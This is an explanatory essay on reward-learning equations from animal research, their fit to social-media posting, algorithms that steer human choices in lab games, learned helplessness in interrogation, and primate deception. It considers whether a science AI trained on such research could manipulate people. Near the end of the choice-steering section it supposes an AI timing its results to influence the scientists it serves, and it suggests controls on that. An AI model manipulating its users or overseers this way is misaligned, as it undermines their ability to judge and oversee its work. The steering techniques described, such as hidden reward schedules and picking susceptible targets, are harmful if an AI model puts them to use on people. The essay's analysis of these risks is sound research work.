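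### Herrnstein's hyperbola

Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist at Harvard, gave pigeons two keys to peck and found that they divided their pecks roughly in proportion to the rewards. If one key supplied two-thirds of the food, it got about two-thirds of the pecks. In 1970, Herrnstein extended this matching rule to a single key. A pigeon with one key still has a choice, because it could be preening or looking around instead. If it divides all its behavior in proportion to reward, then

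B = kR / (R + Re),

where B is the rate of responding, R is the rate of reward for it, Re is the reward from everything else and k is the fastest rate the animal can keep up.

Suppose k is 100 presses a minute and the rat's other activities (Re) are worth 20 pellets an hour. If the lever delivers 20 pellets an hour, the rat will press 50 times a minute. At 60 pellets it will press 75 times, and at 180 only 90. The curve rises steeply and then flattens. (It is a different hyperbola from the one for delay discounting.) The formula also implies that the rat will press less if its other activities improve. With the lever at 60 pellets an hour, raising Re from 20 to 60 cuts pressing from 75 to 50 times a minute.

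### Why richer rewards make animals faster

Herrnstein's formula describes how hard animals work without explaining why. In 2007, Yael Niv, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues offered an explanation based on the cost of time. An animal that waits τ seconds before its next press faces two costs. Hurrying takes effort, which the theory writes as C/τ, so halving the wait doubles the effort cost. Waiting delays every later reward, and each second of delay costs the average reward per second, R̄. The total is

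C/τ + R̄τ.

This is lowest where its derivative, −C/τ² + R̄, equals zero, so the best wait is

τ = √(C/R̄).

If C is 16 and the average reward is 1 per second, the animal should wait 4 seconds. If the average reward rises to 4 per second, it should wait only 2. An animal in richer surroundings loses more reward by waiting, so it should do everything faster, including things that don't earn the reward.

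The same trade-off should apply to someone who posts photographs every few days, if approval from other people works as a reward. That person also decides when to act next, and the derivation does not require the action to be a lever press or the delays to last only seconds.

### Instagram as a Skinner box

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested this on just over a million posts by nearly 4,200 people, treating each post like a rat's lever press and the likes like food. About 850,000 of the posts came from 2,039 Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014. The rest came from picture threads on three forums, about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where people have less financial reason to chase likes.

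They began with two checks that didn't depend on their model. Herrnstein's hyperbola described the relation between likes and posting rates better than a straight line did in all four datasets. A user's past likes also helped predict the time until the next post, even after the analysis accounted for earlier gaps between posts.

Their model then used the theory of Niv and colleagues to follow each user from post to post. After a post that follows a gap of τ and earns R likes, it computes a prediction error:

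δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ.

The prediction error, δ, is the reward minus penalties for effort and waiting. When the latest gap was longer than the one before, the model on average lengthens the next gap if δ is positive and shortens it if δ is negative. The model also uses δ to update R̄, its estimate of the average reward rate. Lindström and colleagues estimated three numbers for each user: a learning rate, a starting pace and a sensitivity to effort.

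The learning model fitted about 70% of the Instagram users better than a model without learning, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. When a user's estimated average reward was high, gaps between posts were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8% to 18% shorter. The researchers sorted users into four groups, and the model without learning fitted one group much better because its members hardly reacted to likes.

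The 70% is less impressive than it sounds because the rival model assumed that each person always posts at one average rate. Almost any model that allowed for busy and quiet spells might have beaten it. The 18% may partly reflect the tendency of people who have been posting slowly to keep posting slowly, since the model calculates a user's average reward partly from the user's past gaps between posts. The check against earlier gaps suggests that likes matter too, but it doesn't show how much of the 18% they explain.

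To test whether likes change behavior, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes as often as they wanted during a 25-minute online session, and gave them likes that supposedly came from other users. Some people received 0 to 9 likes per post in the first half and 10 to 19 in the second, and the others had the reverse. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they received fewer likes (p = 0.013). This experiment is better evidence of cause than the data from a million Instagram posts, but it only measured behavior within one short session.

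Another part of the theory is that the brain tracks average reward through its background level of dopamine. Lindström and colleagues cite an experiment in which a drug that raised this level made people respond faster, but they can't test the connection with their own data.

### Likes and habit on Twitter

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tested reward learning against stronger alternatives. They adapted models of how rats adjust their lever pressing and fitted them to 684,943 posts by 2,696 Twitter users, who had volunteered their account names while taking wellbeing surveys on a university website. They developed their analysis on 1,138 of the users, publicly registered the plan, and then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558.

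They compared seven models. Two described a constant or gradually changing pace with no psychology behind it. One consisted only of habit, two only of reward learning, and two combined habit with reward learning. The reward part has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A user who expects R̂ likes and receives R updates the expectation to

R̂ + α(R − R̂),

and then aims for a gap of C/R̂ before the next post. This looks different from the square-root formula because it uses likes per post instead of reward per day, but the two formulas are compatible. If the likes on a post don't depend on when it appears, someone who waits τ between posts earns a net (R̂ − C/τ)/τ per day, and the gap that maximizes this is proportional to C/R̂. Doubling the likes per post then quadruples the best possible daily reward, and both formulas halve the gap.

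The habit part ignores likes. It keeps a running average H of the user's recent gaps and repeats it. The combined model takes a weighted average of the two:

gap = ωH + (1 − ω)C/R̂,

where ω is the weight on habit. Take a user who has been posting every two days, expects 10 likes and gets 20. With a learning rate of 0.2, the expectation rises to 12. If C is 20, reward learning alone would shorten the gap from 2 days to about 1.67. With half the weight on habit, it shortens only to about 1.83. (The model treats these as averages, and individual gaps vary widely around them.)

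The combined models fitted best in both samples, and also beat the model of Lindström and colleagues. Habit alone couldn't explain the data, because people tended to post again sooner after an unusually popular post, and this pattern didn't appear in data that Turner and colleagues simulated from the models without reward learning. But the effect was very small, with a post that did one standard deviation better than expected shortening the gap before the next post by about 0.03 standard deviations. Half the users in the second sample averaged about one like per post or fewer, so many of them had little reward to learn from.

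Frequent posters relied more on habit, as did older people and men, although these differences were also small. The researchers found no link between any of the model's numbers and wellbeing. They also note that their model is too simple, because it treats all posts as the same action and assumes that likes don't depend on timing, while a real platform may show frequent posters' content to more people. The combined model responded less to surprising likes than real users did, so it probably misses some of their reward learning.

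Both studies therefore indicate that a theory psychologists developed from animals pressing levers over seconds and minutes also describes, weakly but detectably, how people time their posts over hours and days.

### Programs that predict choices

Equations from the animal literature might fit people partly because researchers keep trying the same few. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used a language model to search for others. Their data came from 862 people, 20 rats and 347 fruit flies doing a "bandit" task, named after slot machines, in which the subject repeatedly chooses among options with changing payoffs. The language model wrote short programs that take a subject's last choice and reward, update a memory, and give the probability of each next choice. A computer fitted each program's parameters to some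 of the subjects' data and scored its predictions on other data. The language model then rewrote the best programs, and the cycle repeated. For all three species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written by hand.

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, extended the method to five datasets and called it DataDIVER. The first search looks only for programs that predict accurately, and it produces long, tangled ones. A second search simplifies them while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. The most accurate programs predicted about as well as neural networks on average, but slightly worse on the human data. The simplest programs were easier to understand than the scientists' own models, by one measure of code complexity, and most of them still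 predicted better.

| Subjects | Task | What the new programs added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Choose among four keys for 1 to 100 points | The latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen key |
| Rats | Choose between two ports for a reward or nothing | Several learning systems influence one another |
| Fruit flies | Choose between two odors in a maze | The learning rate changes with recent experience |
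| Monkeys | Choose among three pictures, some of them new | Novelty has its own score, separate from reward |
| Rats | Make a choice that leads by chance to one of two outcomes, which differ in how often they pay | Each option has its own value, and both fade before new learning |

The human program is the most surprising. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, each new reward adjusts an expectation that still reflects older ones. The human program instead keeps only the last payoff from the chosen key, while the values of the other keys drift toward the recent average reward. If people learn this way, the latest reward should encourage them to stay with a key, but earlier rewards should encourage them to switch, because those rewards raised the values of the other keys and no longer count toward the current one. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found this pattern.

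The programs also suggested that people drop a habit abruptly. When people chose one key several times and then switched away once, their chance of returning to it rose with the length of the original run up to about five choices, and fell for longer runs. An ordinary habit model predicts that the chance keeps rising.

Some parts of the programs recur across species. The programs for people and flies track overall recent reward, much as the average-reward theory would suggest, although they use it to adjust learning rather than to set response speed. Programs for several of the datasets store a separate value for each option, and many change how strongly those values influence choice as conditions change. But Kasenberg and colleagues were struck more by how much the programs differed, since scientists commonly use quite similar models for all of these species.

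Some of that difference may come from the tasks. People saw exact scores from four keys, while the rats at the two ports got either a reward or nothing. The programs also differed between the two rat tasks, so a difference between a human program and a rat program need not reflect a difference between the species. A person can easily remember the last score from each of four keys, but probably not what every post earned over several months. That may be why gradual learning fits posting on Twitter but not the human bandit task.

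Kasenberg and colleagues scored each program on new subjects from the same dataset, which tests whether the program found for rats holds for other rats, but not for people. A direct test of transfer would be to refit that program's parameters and use it to predict people's behavior.

The recurring parts are also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem. The language model behind DataDIVER was trained on a great deal of psychology, and some of its instructions called for ideas common in the literature. It may have written similar programs for flies and people because scientists had described both with the same concepts. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* avoids this problem by training networks of one to four units directly on choices. The paper reports that, across six tasks, these networks often predicted the choices of individual animals and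 people better than classical models did.

Good predictions don't guarantee a correct account of the mind either. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) argue in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that automated searches often favor accuracy over plausible structure. When they removed the part of their system that checks structure, its models more often broke known constraints on behavior and agreed less consistently with other measures of cognition. Kasenberg and colleagues similarly treat their programs as hypotheses for scientists to test.

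### What the equations leave out

All these models predict when people act, how often, or which of a few options they choose. They don't predict what anyone will write in a post, or what would change a reader's mind about it. Lindström and colleagues deliberately studied the timing of posts and left their content for later work. The equations have no term for an argument or for a reason to distrust the person making it. Researchers have used similar rules to steer people's choices in experiments, but only where they controlled the rewards.

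Animal research also doesn't show what people find rewarding. Lindström and colleagues had to assume that likes reward people somewhat as food rewards a rat, and they had studies of the human brain to support this. A restricted science AI that had read only about rats would know that richer rewards speed up responses, but it would have no reason to connect this with likes.

A science AI that learned these rules from animal research would also lack the values needed to apply them to people, because researchers estimated the learning rates, effort costs and habit weights in the human models from human behavior. The square-root formula implies that quadrupling the average reward halves the wait for both rats and people, but it can't be used alone to predict whether a particular person waits an hour or a week.

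However, estimating those numbers doesn't take much human data, and the data needn't look like psychology. Lindström and colleagues' forum records contained only the times of posts and the likes they received. Turner and colleagues required at least 80 posts from each user. A system that had learned the equations from research on rats could fit them to a stranger using a table of post times and like counts. A filter that searches text for statements about people would find nothing in that table to remove.

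## Steering human choices with rules from animal learning

Predicting when someone will post again gives little power over them. A manipulator has to use the equations in reverse, starting with the behavior they want and finding the rewards that would produce it. With unlimited rewards, this would take little theory beyond Thorndike's law of effect, which implies that people will come to prefer an option that is always rewarded to one that never is. In the more informative experiments, both options must be rewarded equally often, and the manipulator controls only when the rewards come.

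### Fifty hidden rewards

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced the Choice Engineering Competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A player makes 100 choices between two options and learns after each one whether it earned a cent. Entrants decide which trials reward each option, and must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Their score is the share of choices that go to a target option. The player doesn't know there is a target and never sees what the other option would have paid. In the static track, entrants fix the whole schedule beforehand, while in the dynamic track they submit a program that places each reward based on the player's earlier choices.

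Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare two ways of influencing choices. "Choice architecture", Richard Thaler's term, relies on qualitative principles of psychology. For example, an architect who believes in first impressions might put all the target option's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. A "choice engineer" models the player's choices with an equation and has a computer search for the best of roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules.

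A popular equation for this purpose is Q-learning, which applies an update like the Rescorla-Wagner rule to each option separately. The player then tends to choose whichever option has the higher estimated value. One common formula for that tendency is

P(target) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_T − Q_N))),

where Q_T and Q_N are the values of the target and the other option, and β is how closely the player follows them.

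Only the chosen option's value changes, so a reward on the side the player doesn't choose has no effect. The manipulator can therefore hide the other side's rewards by placing them when the player is likely to choose the target. Suppose β is 3, the target's value is 0.5 and the other side's is 0. The player then chooses the target 82% of the time and has an 18% chance of finding a reward on the other side. If the manipulator could place all 25 of the other side's rewards at such moments, the player would find four or five of them on average, compared with 12 or 13 for someone choosing at random.

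Dan and Loewenstein tried this on simulated players that used Q-learning. With the architect's schedule, which followed a rule of thumb, the players chose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimized for Q-learning raised that to 64%, and a dynamic one raised it to 70%. But schedules optimized for a different model of the player reached only 53% and 52%, so optimizing for the wrong model worked less well than using the rule of thumb.

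### The winning entry

The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. The best entry in either track was RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes it in detail. The 262 people who played against the two nearly identical versions of RaCaS chose the target side over the other 69.8% of the time.

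RaCaS begins by rewarding every second choice of the target. From trial 12 it rewards every third, later every fourth and every fifth, and toward the end it rewards the target more often again. A player who stays with the target sees an easy pattern that changes once it is familiar. If the player tries the other side, the pattern stops until the player commits to the target again. RaCaS places the other side's rewards on the same trials as the target's, when a player who has worked out the pattern has the least reason to try the other side. It puts any remaining rewards for that side in the last few trials.

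This is largely a fixed-ratio schedule with a gradually rising requirement, a standard way to get an animal to do more work for the same food. But the designers got the idea from people. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the winners' own account, colleagues who tested their earlier schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers began to suspect that players enjoyed understanding the pattern as well as winning the money.

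A reader who knew only the pigeon research might have guessed the opposite, because Edmund Fantino reported in 1967 that pigeons preferred a ratio that was sometimes short and sometimes long to a fixed ratio with the same average.

The 69.8% doesn't measure the appeal of patterns alone, because RaCaS also rewarded the target early and hid the other side's rewards. Players got more reward per choice from the target, so an ordinary reward learner would have favored it too. To isolate the effect of the pattern, researchers would need a version of RaCaS that hides rewards just as well but follows an irregular schedule. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think current reward-learning models can't explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a sense of control or a dislike of risk.

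Quantitative models did better in the static track. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release about the results paper by Dan, Ori Plonsky and Loewenstein, reports that the best static schedule came from a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition. CATIE combines several habits, such as repeating the last choice and following a trend. Plonsky, who designed it with Ido Erev, studies human decisions, so the result favors quantitative models of people.

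The win was also narrower than the press release suggests. *Behind RaCaS* reports that its authors' best static entry, which relied on intuition, scored about 64%, not significantly different from the static winner. RaCaS beat the best static schedule by about five percentage points, probably partly because it could react to the player. Q-learning, the closest of these approaches to the animal equations, won neither track.

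### An adversary trained on human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, approached the same game without a theory of how players choose. They first trained a small neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people, whose data Dan and Loewenstein had published for the competition's entrants. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play the game repeatedly against this network and rewarding it each time the network chose the target. The adversary then played against real people. The network received each person's choices as input, and the adversary used the network's internal state to decide where to put the next reward.

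The 157 people who played chose the target 70% of the time, almost exactly the score of RaCaS. In simulations, the adversary typically rewarded the target several times in a row, then less often once the player settled on it. It used up the other side's rewards while the player was choosing the target. If the player switched to the other side, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other side, so the adversary put a reward on the other side just after they left.

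An animal trainer could have suggested some of these tactics, particularly cutting back on rewards once the habit is established. To find out how much the standard equation contributes, compare this adversary with another that Dezfouli and colleagues trained against simulated Q-learners:

| Who placed the rewards | Player | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on Q-learners | Simulated Q-learner | 73.4% |
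| Adversary trained on Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 58.1% |
| Adversary trained on the network fitted to people | Simulated Q-learner | 55.2% |
| Adversary trained on the network fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% |
| Adversary trained on the network fitted to people | 157 people | 70% |
| RaCaS | 262 people | 69.8% |

Against the network that imitated people, the adversary with human data gained 26.4 percentage points over an even split, and the one based only on Q-learning gained 8.1, about three-tenths as much. That fraction could differ for people, because nobody tested the Q-learning adversary on them, and the other adversary's gain was about six points smaller against people than against the network.

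In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the gap. They question the common assumption that a few gradually updated values can both summarize a person's past rewards and drive the next choice. If people remember more about the sequence of wins and losses than Q-learning allows, a schedule designed for Q-learners will often be based on wrong predictions of what people do next.

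The other two games needed human data as well. In one, people pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, which made up 10% of 350 trials. The adversary chose only the order of the symbols and received no information about people's responses. From a network fitted to data from 770 people, it had learned to put more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people made more mistakes with them. The 139 people tested made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is a modest effect, though the adversary had very little control or information.

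In the remaining game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and decided how much to invest with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues had 232 people play with a partner that repaid at random, fitted a network to their investments, and trained two adversaries to take the partner's role. One was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than the random partner had. The other was trained to make the two players' earnings equal, and the gap between them was smaller than with either the random partner or the first adversary.

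The law of effect explains part of this, because people invested more after a generous repayment, much as a rat presses a lever more after getting food. But investors can also foresee that a partner has no reason to repay in the last round. An adversary based only on rat behavior would not account for this kind of suspicion.

The network has to learn human behavior from a few hundred people's choices, which is a small dataset by AI standards. A model can accurately predict a real person's next choice from their record so far and still drift away from human behavior when it plays a whole game by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found this with Centaur, a large model of human choice, in a game where the better of two options switched halfway through. Some of Centaur's simulated players seemed to alternate between the options almost at random instead of following the rewards.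 An adversary trained against such players would learn to exploit mistakes that people don't make.

People also differ in how easily they can be steered. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analyzed the two-option and symbol tasks with networks of only four units and classed 36% of subjects as resistant. A person's behavior before any steering helped predict their susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60). The researchers propose using this measurement to audit platforms for covert steering, but a manipulator could use it to pick targets.

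### From helpless dogs to interrogation

Interrogators have tried to use a finding from animal research on people with a great deal at stake. In 1967, Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman reported that dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks in a different box, even though they only had to jump over a low barrier. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how Seligman and Steven Maier looked for the cause by comparing three groups of dogs. The first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first, but could do nothing to stop them. The third group received no shocks. Only the second group later failed to escape. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and the condition became known as learned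 helplessness.

The basic result held for people. In 1974, Donald Hiroto ran the experiment with loud noise instead of shocks. According to Hiroto and Seligman (1975), people who had been unable to stop the noise later tended to sit through noise they could have stopped. But people also became passive when they were merely told that the task depended on chance, whereas dogs needed dozens of shocks.

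After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA hired two psychologists as contractors to help design its interrogations. One of them had reviewed the research on learned helplessness and theorized that a detainee in that state would cooperate. *'Learned Helplessness'* (McCoy, 2014) describes how the agency brought a psychologist to question Abu Zubaydah, who had already given FBI interrogators important information from his bed in Thailand. The agency held 119 detainees and used its "enhanced" techniques on 39 of them, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Senate Report Calls CIA Tactics Inhumane and Ineffective*. The techniques included waterboarding, confinement in very small spaces and up to 180 hours without sleep.

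The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that the techniques were not an effective way to obtain intelligence or cooperation. According to its foreword, the CIA had earlier concluded from its own experience that coercion "will probably result in false answers". PBS reported that Senate Republicans and former CIA officials disputed the findings, and that the agency admitted serious mistakes but maintained that the program had produced vital intelligence.

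Neither side's case tests learned helplessness, because interrogators used many forms of abuse at once and had no comparison group. The contractor added the idea that helplessness would lead to honest answers, and the dog experiments gave little reason to expect that. The helpless dogs stopped trying to escape, but nobody had shown that they became more obliging. A detainee who has given up has no particular reason to tell the truth. An interrogator who stops the pain when the detainee talks also gives the detainee some control, and the dogs that could stop the shocks with a panel remained able to escape.

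In 2016, after decades of further experiments, mostly on rats, Maier and Seligman argued that their explanation of the dogs had been backward and that animals don't learn helplessness. Prolonged shock strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, and this makes the animal passive whether or not it has learned anything. An animal that can end the shocks detects its control through the prefrontal cortex, which then quiets those cells. Baratta and colleagues describe experiments in which blocking the brainstem cells prevented the passivity, and activating them with a drug produced it in rats that had received no shocks.

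For nearly 50 years, the theory had predicted the animals' behavior fairly well while getting its cause wrong. That error matters when the situation changes, even if it might not matter for repeating the experiment. For example, the old theory predicted that uncontrollable food would also make animals passive, while the new one gives no reason to expect this. The old theory also had difficulty explaining why the dogs recovered within two or three days, since an effect that was literally "learned" should have lasted much longer.

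### Slot machines and apps

Slot machines are a more familiar example of profiting from a rule of animal learning. Skinner compared them to variable-ratio schedules in 1953, but the machines are older than his research, so their inventors can't have taken the idea from his pigeon experiments.

Pigeons make some of the same mistakes as gamblers. Thomas Zentall and Jessica Stagner reported in 2011 that pigeons preferred an option that gave ten pellets one time in five, and otherwise nothing, to one that always gave three. The gamble gave only two pellets on average. When Mikael Molet and colleagues gave people a similar task in 2012, those who gambled in everyday life chose the worse option more often than those who didn't.

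Skinner also suggested that a near miss on a slot machine, such as two cherries and a lemon, would encourage people to keep playing. Jeffrey Pisklak, Joshua Yong and Marcia Spetch tested this in pigeons and people in 2020 and found no such effect in either.

Nir Eyal's handbook *Hooked* (2014) recommends variable rewards as one of four steps in building a habit-forming product, and cites Skinner. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that the people who built social media had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology, and described likes and comments as little hits of dopamine. Loren Brichter, who invented pulling down a feed to refresh it, agreed when a reporter compared the gesture to a slot machine, but said he had never intended it to be addictive.

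These statements are evidence about what designers believed or intended, and Brichter's shows that a feature can resemble a slot machine without anyone planning it. They don't show that unpredictability keeps people using an app. The meme experiment by Lindström and colleagues doesn't show this either, because the number of likes varied from post to post in both halves of the session. Testing the effect of unpredictability would mean giving two groups the same average number of likes, one steadily and the other erratically.

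*Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (Niazi, 2026), a selective review of research on status, rates the direct brain-imaging evidence that online status keeps adults in a reward loop as limited or extrapolated. It rates the direct imaging evidence on teenagers' responses to feedback from peers as moderate.

Platforms also have tools that don't depend on reward schedules. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) describes advertising tailored to a person's inferred traits and "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people toward decisions they didn't intend. A designer who hides a subscription's cancel button relies on knowledge of how people read a screen, which pigeon experiments wouldn't provide.

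### Small stakes and complete control

The games made manipulation easy. Players had two options, no outside information and nobody to ask for advice. They did not know anyone was trying to influence them, and the program controlled every reward. Being steered also cost them only about three cents, so they had little reason to become suspicious. People who played against RaCaS earned about 25 cents in bonuses on average, no more than they would have by clicking at random, while those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28. In a 2021 news release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency where the work took place, Dezfouli called the adversary research "theoretical" but described its implications as potentially staggering.

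Influence in everyday life tends to be much weaker. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges, after correction for publication bias, was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. They consider their result a lower bound, because they chose several of the algorithm's settings arbitrarily and could probably improve them. That may be true within the game, but outside it a nudge is one influence among everything else a person knows and wants, and it usually has one chance to work instead of a hundred.

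A restricted science AI could work out from animal research alone that it should reward a desired choice early, reward it less once it becomes a habit, and offer competing rewards when the person is unlikely to see them. It would probably miss that people are drawn to patterns they can work out and are wary of a partner who has no reason to repay them. But an AI with a log of how a few hundred people had responded to it could start to fill in these gaps, as the adversary did.

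It would also need some control over rewards, and an AI that does useful work already has a little. Dan and Loewenstein give the example of a seminar organizer who knows which guest lectures will be good and spreads them over the year to keep attendance up. An AI that answers scientists' questions for months could time its best results in the same way. This would give it far less influence than control over rewards gave in the games, because scientists can check the results and talk to one another. Filtering the training data wouldn't remove this influence, though, because it comes from the AI's job. To limit it, the operators could restrict what the AI records about scientists' reactions, or have someone else decide when scientists see its results.

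## Primate alliances, deception and the reading of other minds

The programs that steered people's choices in laboratory games controlled every reward and dealt with one player at a time. A chimpanzee that wants more food or matings than its rank allows lacks that control and has to get its way through other chimpanzees, which have their own aims and may be trying to influence it in return. Human manipulators are usually in the same position, so research on primate social life looks riskier for a restricted science AI to read than research on lever pressing.

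The risk of a science AI learning from this research depends partly on how the animals think. If chimpanzees reason about what others know and believe, an accurate account of a scheming chimpanzee also teaches the AI how to influence other minds. The account teaches it less if chimpanzees have only learned which tricks work on whom.

### Two against one

*Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (2026) describes wild chimpanzees as living in communities of a few dozen to over a hundred, with a dominance hierarchy and shifting alliances. Frans de Waal wrote the best-known account of such alliances, *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), after years of watching a captive colony at the zoo in Arnhem, in the Netherlands. In 1976, Yeroen, the oldest of three leading males, lost the top rank to Luit. Nikkie, a younger male, had helped Luit by harassing the females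 who supported Yeroen. Yeroen then sided with Nikkie, and together they ousted Luit.

Yeroen could no longer beat either rival alone, but each needed him against the other. Nikkie was less secure than Luit and had to offer more for Yeroen's support, so Yeroen regained much of his lost access to females. Small parties in coalition governments do well for the same reason. The arrangement collapsed in 1980, when Nikkie and Yeroen fell out and Luit took over again. Some weeks later, Nikkie and Yeroen attacked Luit at night and injured him so badly that he died.

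De Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen reported in 1979 that chimpanzees at Arnhem tended to seek out their opponents soon after a fight, often to kiss. They called this reconciliation, and it makes sense where an animal may later need its opponent as an ally. The chimpanzees also hid their feelings. Oesch (2016), in *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, recounts how one male heard an aggressive challenger behind him and worked his lips until his fearful grin was gone before he turned around.

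Arnhem was a single colony with three serious contenders, and the loser couldn't leave. De Waal's account of their motives is persuasive, but it is one observer's interpretation of a few power struggles. In 1984, Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney tested a narrower claim on wild vervet monkeys in Kenya, that grooming another monkey makes it more likely to support you. Vervets give a particular call when they want help in a fight, and Seyfarth and Cheney played recordings of it from a hidden loudspeaker. Monkeys looked toward the speaker for longer if an unrelated caller had recently groomed them. Among close relatives, recent grooming made no difference.

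The experiment measured only looking, so it doesn't show that the groomed monkey would have joined the fight. But a lasting friendship, in which each monkey does more of everything for the other, can't explain why the same monkey pays more attention to a call an hour after grooming than on another day.

### A catalogue of tricks

In the 1970s, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggested that primates needed their intelligence mainly to deal with one another. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this into the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved larger brains because they compete with groupmates for food and mates, and those that could outwit the others left more offspring.

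Byrne and Whiten took deception as the clearest sign of this kind of intelligence. They surveyed researchers who knew a wide range of primate species and collected every record that fitted their definition of tactical deception. Under that definition, an animal had to use a normal behavior in a setting where another animal would probably misread it, and benefit from the misreading, but it didn't have to intend to deceive.

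In one famous case, a young baboon came across an adult female who had dug up a root. He looked around and screamed. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the root. He may have understood that his mother would think he was under attack. Or he may once have screamed in real fear near an adult with food, got the food by accident, and learned to repeat the scream, much as Thorndike's cats learned to open their boxes.

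Byrne and Nadia Corp used the catalogue to test the hypothesis in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). The neocortex, the outer part of the brain, is unusually large in primates. Among 18 species, those with a larger neocortex deceived more often, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*.

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, looked for the cause in cooperation instead. In their model, an animal that cooperates gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help back, but they mistakenly help open cheats a fraction s of the time. Deceivers also cheat, but pay a cost d to hide it, and cooperators fail to notice with probability q. A deceiver among cooperators therefore gets help in a fraction q + s − qs of its encounters. It does better than they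 do if

b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c.

Suppose receiving help is worth 1.5 points and giving it uses up 0.5. Cooperators among themselves then earn 1 point per round. An open cheat gives nothing and gets only 20% of the usual benefit, or 0.3 points. A deceiver gets the full benefit when it escapes notice and an open cheat's share when it doesn't, but loses 0.1 points per round to the effort of deceiving. If it escapes notice 80% of the time, it earns 1.16 points, so deception spreads. At 50%, it earns 0.8 and deception dies out. Successful deceivers eventually ruin themselves in this version because they replace the cooperators they depend on. But the two can coexist if deception gets easier to spot as it becomes more common. Each new form of cooperation then gives deceivers something else to exploit.

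McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species, using Byrne and Whiten's catalogue and later reports. They gave each species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young. Species with more points had more recorded deception, after controlling for neocortex size and the number of papers published on each species (p = 0.010 for free-ranging animals). Neocortex size had no significant effect of its own, but with so few species the estimate for free-ranging animals was too uncertain to exclude a sizable one, so the result doesn't refute Byrne and Corp.

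Both analyses rely on a catalogue that consists almost entirely of anecdotes, which weakens them both. An expert who sees a baboon scream and get a root is likely to remember it, but nobody counted the times a baboon screamed and got nothing. Observers who think apes are clever may also recognize deception more readily in an ape than in a lemur, and that bias alone would produce a correlation between recorded deception and brain size. McNally and Jackson adjusted for how much scientists had studied each species, but not for what the observers expected to see, and they call their result initial support.

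Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, make a different objection. If living in a group means being exploited, the hypothesis doesn't explain why primates stay. Hoofed animals that gather on rich pasture should also have become cunning and large-brained, and they haven't. Dunbar and Shultz think Machiavellian behavior is more likely a consequence of living in large groups than the reason for large brains. (Robin Dunbar is the originator of a rival theory, which gives the credit to the demands of keeping a close-knit group together.)

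For someone trying to learn about people, what the tricks are matters more than why they evolved. A chimpanzee called Santino used two at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, where he liked to throw stones and lumps of concrete at visitors. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) reports that a guide moved the visitors back whenever Santino made an aggressive display. After this happened three times in a row, he strolled toward them with two pieces of concrete in his hand, stopped to bite into a floating apple, and threw once he was within range. He later hid projectiles under heaps of hay near the visitors' area.

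Osvath and Karvonen think the chimpanzee could imagine how absent visitors would behave. His stroll doesn't require that ability, because he could have learned from three failed attempts that a display spoils the throw. His use of the hay is harder to explain without it, but this evidence comes from only one chimpanzee.

### Out of reach or out of sight

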